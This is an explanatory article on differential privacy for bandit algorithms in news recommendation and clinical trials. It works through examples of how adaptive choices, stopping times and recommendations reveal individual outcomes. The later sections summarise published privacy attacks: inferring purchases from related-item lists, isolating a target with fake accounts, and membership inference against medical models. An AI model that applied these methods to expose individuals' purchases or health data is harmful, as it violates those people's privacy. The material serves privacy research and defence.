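# Differential privacy for bandit algorithms in recommendation and healthcare

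## Bandit algorithms and differential privacy

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options, sees the result of that option only, and uses it to improve later choices. Websites use bandit algorithms to pick news articles and advertisements, and medical researchers can use them to decide which treatment the next patient in a trial receives. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output of a procedure. It is relevant to bandit algorithms because their choices depend on the clicks or health outcomes of earlier people, and someone who watches the choices may be able to infer this data.

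### The bandit problem

In 1933 William R. Thompson, a researcher at Yale, asked how doctors should divide patients between two treatments while still learning which is better. In the design that later became standard, researchers fix the number of patients in advance, split them equally at random and analyse the results once, at the end (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, 2026). Patients continue to receive a treatment even if early results show that it is clearly worse. Thompson wanted to shift patients towards the better treatment as the evidence came in. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry quotes the benefit Thompson hoped for: "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

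Thompson's rule gives the first treatment to a proportion P of patients and the second to the rest, where P is the probability, given the results so far, that the first treatment is better. In *On the Theory of Apportionment*, Thompson (1935) preferred this to other sliding scales because the risk that a patient gets the first treatment when it is worse, P(1 − P), equals the risk of the opposite mistake, so neither treatment has an unfair advantage. He tested the rule by shuffling ball bearings in a cardboard box and using their order to decide each assignment. In four runs of 40 imaginary patients, one treatment always failed and the other failed about half the time. The rule gave the useless treatment to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients, compared with 20 per run under an equal split.

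Bandit algorithms take their name from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) retells the usual story of a gambler who faces a machine with several levers, or arms, and can learn how well each one pays only by pulling it. Researchers still call each option (a treatment, a dose, an article) an arm, and they call the result observed after choosing it the reward.

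A news site has the same problem on a far larger scale. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated choosing articles for the Yahoo! front page as a bandit problem. The articles in the current pool are the arms, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks on the article shown and 0 otherwise. The site never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. Before it chooses, it has some information about the visitor, such as age or past reading, which is called the context. On a dataset of more than 33 million recorded events, their algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context.

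The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm, the regret after T choices is

Regret(T) = T·μ* − (expected total reward actually collected).

Suppose 5% of visitors click on the best article. Showing it to 100,000 visitors would earn 5,000 clicks on average. An algorithm that starts without knowing which article is best and collects 4,600 clicks on average has a regret of 400. Where context matters, regret is measured against the best arm for each visitor.

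Some regret is unavoidable because the algorithm has to try arms that may turn out to be bad. Trying an arm to learn about it is called exploration, and choosing the arm that currently looks best is called exploitation. A rule that only exploits can fail badly. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy rule, which always chooses the arm with the highest estimate, on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the 0.7 arm succeeds on its first couple of tries, its estimate rises above the 0.5 starting estimate of the untried arms. The greedy rule then keeps choosing that arm, whose estimate settles near 0.7, and never tries the better ones.

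### Two ways to choose

Most private algorithms in the literature build on one of two rules, and one example from Russo and colleagues is enough to compare them. Arm 1 has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, arm 2 in 400 of 1,000, and arm 3 in 2 of 5. Arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1. Arm 3 has the same average as arm 2, but five tries are very little evidence.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives each arm the benefit of the doubt. The version by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, scores each arm as

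average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times that arm has had a turn, and then takes the arm with the highest score. In the example t is 2,005. The scores come to about 0.72 for arm 1, 0.52 for arm 2 and 2.14 for arm 3, so arm 3 goes next. A score of 2.14 is absurd as an estimate of a success rate, but it makes sure that somebody tries the arm. If arm 3 keeps succeeding 40% of the time, its score falls below that of arm 1 after roughly 150 tries in all.

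Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of this rule grows at most logarithmically with the number of choices it makes. Going from a thousand visitors to a million doubles the main term of their bound, while the regret of a rule that never improved would grow a thousandfold. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no rule with consistently low regret can make regret grow more slowly than logarithmically.

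Thompson sampling, the modern form of the 1933 idea, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true success rate, which is wide for an arm with few tries and narrow for an arm with many. At each step it draws a success rate at random from each arm's distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. In the example, it selects arm 1 with probability 0.82, arm 3 with probability 0.18 and arm 2 almost never. An arm's selection probability equals the probability, given the evidence, that it is the best arm, which is the rule Thompson originally proposed. According to *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), Thompson sampling generally has slightly weaker theoretical guarantees than UCB rules but often performs better in practice.

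The UCB rule is deterministic, which is the important difference for privacy. Given the same history, it makes the same choices, apart from ties.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. Researchers call such datasets neighbours. Let M be a randomised procedure (a "mechanism") that takes a dataset and produces an output, perhaps a statistic or a list of decisions. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set O of possible outputs,

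Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in O].

Because D and D′ can swap places, the bound holds in both directions. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. The definition makes no assumption about how the data arose or what an observer already knows.

Authors differ on what "except for one record" means. In the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) compare datasets that differ by adding or removing one record. In *Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy*, Jourdan and Azize (2025) instead replace one record with another, which suits a trial where every patient has some outcome. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so the same ε can give a guarantee up to twice as strong under replacement.

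Differential privacy requires randomness. To prove this, Dwork and Roth start from a deterministic procedure that gives different outputs on two datasets. If the first dataset is turned into the second one record at a time, then at some step changing a single record must change the output. An observer who knows all the other records can then infer that record from the output. The UCB rule above therefore cannot be differentially private as it stands, since it is deterministic and its choices depend on individual clicks.

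A survey technique older than DP illustrates the scale of ε. To ask people about something illegal or embarrassing, the researcher tells each respondent to flip a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Respondents therefore say "yes" with probability 3/4 if they have done the thing and 1/4 if they have not. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can tell for certain from a single answer whether that person has done it, but the researcher can estimate the true proportion by doubling the share of "yes" answers and subtracting a half. This is an example of local DP, in which each person randomises their data before anyone else receives it.

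The table shows what three values of ε mean. The third column gives the highest probability an output can have after one person's record changes, if its probability was 0.1% before the change. The last column considers an observer who knows everyone else's data, thinks two possible records for this person are equally likely, and then sees the output.

| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | A 0.1% output becomes at most | A 50% suspicion becomes at most |
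|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1 the observer learns almost nothing about the individual, while at ε = 5 the guarantee alone allows the observer to become nearly certain. These are upper bounds on the leak. Dwork and Roth point out that a procedure can fail to meet even a loose bound because of one very unlikely output or a pair of datasets that would never occur in real life. A large ε guarantees little privacy, but the actual leak could be anywhere from trivial to total.

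### Adding noise and keeping count

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise to a number before publishing it. How much noise depends on the sensitivity of the calculation, which is the most that one person's record can change the result. The Laplace mechanism draws noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall away exponentially on both sides, and sets its scale to

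sensitivity / ε.

The scale is also the average size of the error.

In an example from Dwork and Roth, with numbers added here, a researcher asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. If the exact answers are 40 and 39, Mr X has the trait, although both questions were about a large group. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. With ε = 0.5 the noise has scale 2, and the database might return 41.3 for the first question. Even if the researcher knows the second count exactly, an answer of 41.3 is only e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if Mr X has the trait as if he does not. The noisy answers are off by 2 on average, and by 6 or more about one time in twenty. This error is the same whether the database holds sixty people or sixty thousand, so differential privacy distorts results from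 large datasets much less than results from small ones.

Each release computed from the same data uses up part of the privacy budget. If one procedure is ε₁-differentially private and another is ε₂-differentially private, publishing both outputs is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private, a property called composition. Ten interim reports on the same patients at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 1. A bandit algorithm may make millions of decisions from one growing record, so simply adding the ε of each decision would exhaust any reasonable budget almost at once.

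Group privacy concerns several records at once. A procedure that is ε-differentially private for one record is kε-differentially private for a group of k records. For a family of five in the same health survey, ε = 0.1 becomes 0.5. If a site counts each click as a separate record, ε = 0.1 per click becomes ε = 5 for a reader who has clicked on fifty articles.

Post-processing a differentially private output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, provided that the calculation does not go back to the raw data. Dwork and Roth write that an analyst cannot increase the privacy loss "simply by sitting in a corner and thinking about the output". Designers of private algorithms rely heavily on this property. For example, if a noisy average is private, any decision that a program makes from that average alone is also private.

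Many algorithms satisfy a weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance to the inequality:

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ.

Roughly, the ε bound may fail with probability δ. In return, the total loss over many releases can grow much more slowly than simple addition implies, for small ε roughly with the square root of their number. But δ has to be tiny. Consider a trial with 500 patients and a procedure that publishes each patient's full record with probability 1/500. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/500, and on average it exposes one patient completely. (In work on best-arm identification, the task of finding the best arm with a set confidence, δ usually stands for something else: the permitted chance of naming the wrong arm.)

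### What differential privacy does not promise

Dwork (2011) explains the limits of the guarantee with a parable. A study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary's insurer knows she smokes and raises her premiums. The study has left her worse off, and the insurer now knows more about her health. Yet her premiums would have risen even if she had refused to take part. Differential privacy covers only the effect of including her record, so by this definition the study has not violated her privacy. The finding may also help her if it persuades her to quit.

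Dwork and Roth show that no useful study can prevent everyone from learning anything about Mary. Someone who believed that all people have two left feet would learn something about her from any accurate survey of feet. Encryption can hide a message from an eavesdropper because the eavesdropper and the intended reader are different people. With published research, the reader is also the potential snoop, so withholding everything from the snoop would withhold it from the reader too.

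In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues do not count the discovery of a correlation as an attack. They reserve the term for methods that extract something specific to the dataset, such as the secret attributes of nearly everyone in it, or whether a particular person's data were used. Differential privacy directly limits the second kind of attack, called membership inference, and a smaller ε makes the limit tighter.

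People may feel little difference between a disclosure of their own data and an inference drawn from data about others. If a study finds that a visible trait almost always goes with a private one, anyone who sees the first can guess the second, even if the analysis was perfectly private. A news recommender can make similar guesses possible. If it finds that teenagers click on stories about gadgets and older readers on stories about retirement, an observer who knows a visitor's age can predict the visitor's interests, even on a first visit. Differential privacy limits only what the observer could add to that prediction from the visitor's own clicks.

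## How adaptive choices reveal the data behind them

A trial that tosses a fair coin for each patient can publish the list of who received which treatment without revealing anything about their outcomes. With twelve patients and two treatments, every possible list has a probability of (1/2)^12, or about 0.024%, whether all patients recover or none do. Publishing the list is therefore differentially private with ε = 0. This guarantee no longer holds once results influence later choices, even if nobody outside the trial sees a result.

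### Rules that follow the last result

The simplest example is the play-the-winner rule, which Marvin Zelen proposed in 1969. *Response-adaptive randomization* (Zhang, 2014) defines it as giving the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. Suppose a hospital uses this rule and publishes the treatments in order but keeps the outcomes secret. Anyone who knows the rule can infer every outcome except the last patient's by checking whether the next patient received the same treatment.

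| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment (published) | A | A | B | B | B | A |
| Outcome (secret) | recovered | not recovered | recovered | recovered | not recovered | ? |

Patient 2 was also given A, so patient 1 must have recovered. Patient 3 was given B, so patient 2 must not have recovered. Only the last patient's outcome stays hidden, because no later patient's treatment depends on it.

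Wei and Durham added randomness to the rule in 1978. *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* (Bowden and Trippa, 2017) describes a version that uses an imaginary urn with one ball for each of two treatments. The researchers draw a ball to choose the first patient's treatment, then put it back. If the patient recovers, they add another ball of the same type, and if not, they add one of the other type. The second patient then has a 2/3 chance of getting the first patient's treatment after a recovery and a 1/3 chance after a failure. Suppose an observer initially thinks recovery and failure are equally likely. After seeing both patients get the same treatment, the observer should raise the probability that the first patient recovered from 1/2 to 2/3.

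Researchers used a rule of this kind in a much-debated trial published in 1985. It compared ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, with conventional treatment for critically ill newborns. The first infant received ECMO and survived, the second received conventional treatment and died, and the next ten all received ECMO and survived (Pawel and Held, 2025, *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*). These outcomes are public, but the trial still provides a real sequence of treatments for measuring how much the order of treatments reveals about the outcomes.

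With the one-ball urn and the actual outcomes, that order of treatments has a probability of 1/26. If the infant on conventional treatment had survived and all the other outcomes had been the same, the probability would have been 1/156. The ratio is 6. An observer who knew the other eleven outcomes and was undecided about this infant would become 86% sure of the death. The same calculation gives a ratio of 3 for the first infant, 4 for the third, 2 for the sixth and 1 for the twelfth, whose outcome came too late to affect anybody's treatment. (Pawel and Held put the probability of the sequence at 2.8% under the trial's rule, while the one-ball urn gives 3.8%, so the real rule may have differed in some detail.)

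### The leak from Thompson sampling

Suppose a trial uses Thompson sampling to choose between treatments A and B, with uniform priors, so every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for both at the start. Patient 1 receives A. The next m patients also receive A, and all m recover. The published list of treatments is m + 1 As. How much can a reader learn about patient 1 from this list?

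Nobody has received B, so the distribution of its success rate is still uniform between 0 and 1. A random number drawn from that distribution falls below any given value in that range with probability equal to the value. A's chance of selection is the probability that it beats B, so it equals the average of A's distribution. After s recoveries among k patients, that average is (s + 1)/(k + 2). The next table gives the chance that each patient receives A.

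| Patient | Chance of A if patient 1 recovered | Chance of A if patient 1 did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 9/11 | 1.11 |

To get the probability of the whole row of As, multiply the chances for patients 2 to m + 1:

if patient 1 recovered: (2/3) · (3/4) · … · ((m + 1)/(m + 2)) = 2/(m + 2)

if patient 1 did not: (1/3) · (2/4) · … · (m/(m + 2)) = 2/((m + 1)(m + 2))

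Patient 1 had a 1/2 chance of receiving A in both cases, so this factor cancels when the first line is divided by the second, leaving m + 1. The row of As is therefore m + 1 times as likely if patient 1 recovered as it is if patient 1 did not recover.

The privacy loss is the natural logarithm of this ratio, ln(m + 1), and ε must be at least that large. The loss is 0.69 for m = 1, 2.30 for m = 9 and 4.61 for m = 99. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that patient 1 recovered would raise that estimate to 67%, 91% and 99%, respectively. The loss grows without limit as m increases, so no single ε holds for Thompson sampling with these priors in trials of every length. For a trial with n patients, ε must be at least ln n.

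One run is enough to prove this because differential privacy has to hold for every possible run, but it does not show that most patients are this exposed. Even in this run, the ratio for patient j out of n is n/j, so everyone in the second half of the trial has a ratio of 2 or less. Patient 1 is the most exposed because all later choices depend partly on that patient's result. The calculation assumes an observer who already knows that all the other patients recovered.

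Other runs leak far more but almost never happen. Suppose patient 1 receives A, the next nine patients all receive B, and none of the nine recovers. The published list is then 10!, or about 3.6 million, times as likely if patient 1 did not recover as if patient 1 did. Even if patient 1 did not recover and B never works, the list has a probability of only about 1 in 78,000, because Thompson sampling tends to move away from a treatment that keeps failing. By contrast, ten As in a row have a probability of 1 in 11 if everyone on A recovers. The weaker (ε, δ) version of differential privacy can allow for very unlikely runs through δ. *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private* (Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings, 2024) proved that Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors satisfies this version without modification, although the privacy loss grows with the number of rounds.

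### What ordinary runs reveal

An observer who sees none of the outcomes can still estimate the average reward of every arm from the sequence of choices. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this "inverse bandit" problem in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. They assume that the observer knows which algorithm is running and either knows the best arm's average reward or only wants to estimate how far the other arms fall below it. They built estimators for a UCB algorithm and for one that drops arms as soon as they look clearly worse, and both estimators become accurate as the run gets longer. The time at which the algorithm drops an arm is informative because it drops a terrible arm sooner than a mediocre one.

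Not every algorithm leaks in this way. Guo and colleagues give the example of one that chooses arms at random for a set number of rounds and then commits to the arm with the highest average reward. The random choices reveal nothing about the rewards, as in a trial that assigns treatments by coin toss, and only the final commitment depends on the data.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, tried to recover the algorithm's running estimates of the gaps between arms, which are closer to the raw data. The observer does not need to know the exact algorithm but needs good estimates of the probability that it chooses each arm. For the family of algorithms they analyse, which approximate Thompson sampling, an observer who knows the exact probabilities and a few settings, such as the noise level, can recover these gap estimates exactly. The method works only while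 the algorithm is still exploring. Once it chooses one arm nearly all the time, many different sets of gap estimates would produce almost the same behaviour, so small errors in the probabilities cause large errors in the recovered gaps.

Average rewards and gaps are mostly facts about the arms, and learning them does not in itself violate anyone's differential privacy. Privacy is at risk when an observer can compare the estimates just before and just after one person. In the Thompson sampling example, suppose that patient 1 recovered and that the trial published each patient's chance of receiving A along with the treatment. A move from 2/3 to 3/4 would mean that patient 2 had recovered, and a move from 2/3 to 1/2 would mean that patient 2 had not. Publishing the probabilities would undo the protection of the random draws, and the trial would leak as much as one that used the play-the-winner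 rule.

### Who sees the choices

Each user of a website sees some of the algorithm's choices. *When Privacy Meets Partial Information* (Azize and Basu, 2022) describes a recommendation system that uses each user's clicks to improve its next recommendations. A change in one user's preferences changes what the system recommends afterwards, so the site can keep its click records secret and still reveal the preference. For example, twenty visitors might ignore an article before the twenty-first clicks on it, and within minutes the site starts showing it to other people. Anyone who knows who was on the site just before that can make a good guess about who clicked.

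Later users are the first group of possible observers, and some may have opened an account just to watch. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2015), in *Algorithms for Differentially Private Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that researchers had already extracted private information about users of Amazon and Facebook by tracking changes in what the systems displayed. Advertisers see less of the site, but they usually receive figures on how often their advertisements appeared and to what sort of audience. If a bandit algorithm chooses the advertisements, those figures depend partly on who clicked.

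In a clinical trial, doctors and nurses learn what their own patients receive unless the trial is blinded. The staff who coordinate the trial may see the whole allocation sequence but not the outcomes at each hospital. Regulators and readers of the trial report may later see a complete record. *Concentrated Differential Privacy for Bandits* (Azize and Basu, 2023) considers such a published record in an example called DoctorBandit. A new patient arrives each day, the algorithm recommends one of several medicines, and the patient's reaction stays secret while the sequence of medicines becomes public.

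A patient's outcome can leak only through what happens afterwards, since it cannot affect treatments that other people have already received. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) therefore defines privacy only in terms of the allocations made after that patient. The paper also assumes that communication about the patient's own visit is secure, so that outsiders do not see which treatment the patient received. That assumption matters when the algorithm uses context. If patients with a certain genotype tend to get a lower dose, anyone who learns a patient's dose can make a guess about the genotype without any data from later patients.

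### Doses, stopping times and recommendations

A trial often reveals more than the list of treatments given. In the dose-finding trial that Jourdan and Azize use as their main example, a physician chooses one of several doses for each new patient based on earlier results and records whether it had the desired effect. The physician then stops the trial and recommends a dose. The outcomes may stay secret, but the health authorities receive a detailed report with every dose in order and the final recommendation. The length of the list also shows when the trial stopped. Jourdan and Azize treat the doses, the stopping time and the recommendation together as the output that a privacy guarantee must cover.

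The recommendation can reveal a patient's outcome even if the doses do not. Suppose ten patients received a low dose and ten a high dose, and the physician recommends the dose that worked for more patients, or the low dose if they tie. An observer knows that the low dose worked for six of its ten patients and that the high dose worked for six of nine, but does not know the tenth patient's result. If the physician recommends the high dose, the observer can infer that it worked for the tenth patient too.

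Stopping times leak information in a similar way, even in a trial that tests only one treatment and has no allocation to adapt. *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (Zhang, Mei and Cummings, 2022) starts from a stopping rule devised by Abraham Wald. After each observation, the analyst calculates how much more likely the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and takes the logarithm. The test ends when this number rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one.

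Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug cures 60% of patients or only 40%, and will accept a 5% risk of error in either direction. Each recovery adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to the running total, and each failure subtracts the same amount. With limits at plus and minus ln 19, or about 2.94, the trial ends in the drug's favour as soon as recoveries outnumber failures by eight.

Now suppose the researchers announce only that the trial ended in the drug's favour after 40 patients. The 40th patient must have recovered, because otherwise the lead would not have reached eight. The 39th must have recovered too, because the lead was seven after that patient and could have fallen to seven only from eight, which would already have ended the trial. Of the first 38 patients, 22 recovered and 16 did not, but readers cannot tell which from the announcement. If the trial had ended after eight patients,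 the stopping time would have revealed that all of them recovered.

Zhang and colleagues warn that fully sequential trials, which check the results after every patient, put the privacy of patients seen shortly before the end at particular risk. The sequence of treatment allocations exposes the earliest patients most, because they influence the most later choices. In the ECMO trial, the order of treatments revealed nothing about the twelfth infant, but the decision to stop for efficacy immediately afterwards could have revealed something. Less frequent checks spread the risk across more patients. If a committee looks at the results only after every 20 patients, stopping the trial shows that the total had crossed the limit by that date, and the last patient is no more exposed than the other 19 in the batch.

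Checks after every patient used to be impractical, partly because a monitoring committee is hard to convene that often. Zhang and colleagues say better statistics and computing have made such checks feasible, and cite a trial of an implanted defibrillator as an example.

### What the observer has to know already

To use these inferences to learn about a particular patient, an observer has to know which entry in the list is that patient's. A relative may know when the patient joined, and in a small trial that enrols one person a week, the date is enough to identify the entry. Sometimes the treatment alone is enough. Only one infant in the ECMO trial received conventional treatment, so anyone who knew that a particular child received it could find the child's entry without knowing the order of enrolment.

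The observer also needs to know roughly what rule turned results into choices. This is easier to learn in medicine than on a commercial website, because medical researchers normally write down the protocol before the trial starts and often publish it. The largest ratios above apply only to someone who knows nearly everyone else's outcome. Few real observers know that much, but Tossou and Dimitrakakis want the protection to hold even against an adversary who knows the identity of every patient.

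On a busy news site, the main obstacle to isolating one person's click is the number of other people. Thousands of clicks may arrive between two recommendations that the same observer sees, and most are on popular articles, whose averages barely change with one more click. Isolating a click is easier when few people have seen the item and the observer can check the recommendations just before and just after that person's visit.

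## Attacks on recommender systems and medical models

This kind of before-and-after check worked on real websites as early as 2011. In *You Might Also Like*, Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues used lists that any visitor could see to infer what individual people had bought, read or listened to. They saved the lists at intervals and looked at what had changed, without stealing records or setting up fake accounts.

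### Watching related-item lists

Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought" is a list of related items, and many other sites have similar lists. Software compiles them from all customers' purchases. When someone who owns book A buys book B, the link between the two books strengthens slightly, and B may move up A's list.

The attacker has to know some of the target's items already, perhaps from public reviews. Every day the attacker saves the related-item lists for those items and compares them with the previous day's. If another item appears or climbs in many of these lists at about the same time, the target has probably just added it. A climb in only one list doesn't show this, since thousands of people use the site and any of them could have caused it.

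Suppose Anna has reviewed a beekeeping manual, a history of Estonian railways and a collection of chess endgames. On Tuesday, a guide to living with bipolar disorder appears in the related-items lists for all three. Few other people own that combination, so Anna is the likely buyer. Bestsellers help the attacker much less, because their lists change with general trends. The attacker can require more matching lists before drawing a conclusion, which gives fewer guesses but a higher share of correct ones.

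Calandrino and colleagues tried this mostly on people whose true records they could check.

| System | People attacked | What the attacker already knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch, a site that recommended things based on quiz answers | 5 volunteers | 15 answers each | A third of the secret answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 3 very active users | 200 books each | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
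| Last.fm, a music service | 9 users | Each user's 500 most-played tracks | For one user, 557 correct inferences at 21% accuracy, or 7 at 70% |
| Simulated recommender with Netflix data | About 1,570 active users | Half of each user's film ratings | 4.5% of a month's ratings at 90% accuracy |

The samples on real sites are tiny. The Hunch volunteers had 25 secret answers between them, so a third of them is about eight. Hunch was also unusually easy to attack because it published the correlations between all pairs of answers. The attack assumed that the targeted user would answer a chosen set of questions in one sitting. The LibraryThing users had been adding 30 to 40 books a month. If they kept up that pace during the four-month experiment, the roughly 29 correct guesses per user covered about a fifth of their new books.

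The attack did worse on Last.fm, partly because the site updated its lists only once during the experiment, after about four months. By then each person's listening had mixed with that of millions of others.

On Amazon, the attack produced 290,182 guesses about customers' purchases in a month. Nobody could check most of them because Amazon does not publish purchases, and the only evidence that any were correct is three cases in which the customer later reviewed the item. In one, a gay-themed film entered the related-item lists of five things a customer had reviewed, and the customer reviewed the film within a month. Three cases are weak evidence of accuracy, but the film case shows how sensitive a correct guess could be.

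The Netflix simulation is the best test of scale. The active users made about 1,510 ratings in the month, so 4.5% is about 68, or one for every 23 users. Calandrino and colleagues limited the system to 10,000 people. If they had included all 460,000 in the dataset, dozens of people would have rated the same popular films on the same day, making it much harder to pick out one person.

Two results suggest that the attack leaks Anna's own data, rather than only predicting what people like her usually buy. In a simulation of eight Hunch users, the attack got 74% of the secret answers right, while a standard predictor with access to the same statistics got 34%. In the Netflix simulation, the typical film the attack inferred ranked below the top 1,000 that a recommender would have predicted for that user. Obscure choices were the easiest to detect.

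These recommenders were not bandit algorithms, but a bandit algorithm's averages also react most to clicks on items that few people have seen. If three of 50 visitors have clicked on an article, its average click rate becomes 7.8% if the next visitor clicks and 5.9% if they don't. After 50,000 visitors, the difference would be 0.002 percentage points. With a deterministic UCB rule, a small difference like this can visibly change which article is shown.

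Thompson sampling makes the attack harder because a click changes only the probability of showing the article. If one click raises that probability from 10% to 12%, the attacker needs roughly 2,000 page loads before the click and 2,000 after it to see a difference of two standard errors. Other people's clicks also change the probability during that time. Success on a related-item list therefore does not imply similar success against a randomised bandit algorithm on a busy site.

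Calandrino and colleagues outline an attack on recommenders that suggest items liked by the users most similar to each person. The attacker creates several fake accounts and gives each of them about eight items that the target is known to have. The closest matches for each fake account are then the other fakes and the target, so any further item the site recommends to it must come from the target's history. A bandit algorithm that pools data from similar users could have the same problem.

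### Reading a personal page

A page of recommendations for one reader depends much more on that reader's history than a related-item list, which is the same for every visitor, and a single copy of the page may be enough for an attack. In *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022) gave an attacker ten items that a system had shown to a user, without saying which ones the user clicked. The attacker had to name the five items the user had clicked just before seeing those ten. They point out that companies guard click histories closely but may share logs of what the system displayed more widely, for example between departments.

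The researchers used data from a news site (94,057 users and 34,376 articles) and from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site (7,963 users and 64,573 answers). They trained a neural network on pages and click histories from 80% of the users, and tested it on another 10% whose histories were not in the training data. A real attacker would therefore first need a large set of real click histories, or some substitute.

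With up to 50 guesses for each set of five clicks, the best version of the attack recovered 88% of the clicks on the news site and 24% on Zhihu. On the news site, this means that about four of the up to 50 guesses were correct. With 25 guesses, the figures fell to 59% and 15%.

Fifty articles picked at random would cover only about 0.15% of the news catalogue, so the attack clearly extracts some information. It is harder to tell how much of that information is personal, because clicks are concentrated on a few big stories, and guessing the most-read articles would also get many clicks right. Xin and colleagues compare versions of their attack with each other but not with this baseline.

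Xin and colleagues tested a defence that replaces some of the displayed items with random ones. On Zhihu, replacing a fifth of the items reduced the attack's success by about 40% and kept about 80% of the recommendation accuracy. Replacing the items most similar to the user's history hid more of that history but reduced accuracy more than replacing the least similar ones. The attacker's network was trained only on unaltered pages, so retraining it on pages with random items might make the attack more successful. Xin and colleagues compare the defence to differential privacy but do not prove a bound on how much information leaks.

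This attack fits a personalised bandit algorithm better than the attack on public lists does, because such an algorithm produces this kind of display log. But a reader's clicks are revealed through that same reader's page, so a privacy guarantee that limits only what other people receive would not stop the attack.

### Membership in medical training data

Attackers of medical AI usually try to determine whether a particular patient's data were used to train a model, which is called membership inference. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, tested this attack on seven clinical datasets.

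| Dataset | Contents | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays from 64,539 patients | 14 common chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays from 65,379 patients | The same 14 conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms from 19,429 women | Breast density |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images, number of patients unknown | Non-neoplastic, benign or malignant |
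| FairVision | 28,542 eye images, one per patient | Eye diseases and their severity |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms from 18,869 patients | Types of heart condition |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records from 201,213 patients | Admission to hospital |

The attacker is an ordinary user of the model who already has the patient's record, such as an X-ray. The attacker submits it once and receives a prediction, say a 78% chance of pneumonia. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records from their training data. To judge whether 78% is suspiciously high, the attacker compares it with the output of reference models trained on similar data.

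To measure the risk for each patient, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of 100 models and absent from that of the other 100. They then calculated an area-under-the-curve (AUC) score for each record. This is the probability that a randomly chosen model trained on the record is more confident about it than a randomly chosen model that was not. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that the attacker can always tell. If confidence follows a bell curve in both groups of models, the score is

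AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the confidence in each group, measured in log-odds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If a hypothetical patient's average confidence is 2.0 with the record and 1.0 without it, and the standard deviation is 0.3 in both groups, the score is 0.99. With averages of 1.05 and 1.0, the score would be 0.55. A patient with several records is given the highest of their scores, because identifying any one record reveals that the patient took part.

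In all seven datasets, the attack was highly successful on a small group of patients, although its success across all records was close to chance. For example, if the attack scores 0.99 on 1% of patients and 0.50 on everyone else, its average is 0.505. An audit that reported only this average would miss the patients at risk.

Larger models exposed many more patients. On the skin dataset, no patient scored 0.95 or higher with the smallest model, but the share who did rose to one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and finally one in ten as the models grew. The largest model, which was pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary images, also gave much better diagnoses. On CheXpert, the risk also rose with model size, although the largest models diagnosed less well than smaller ones.

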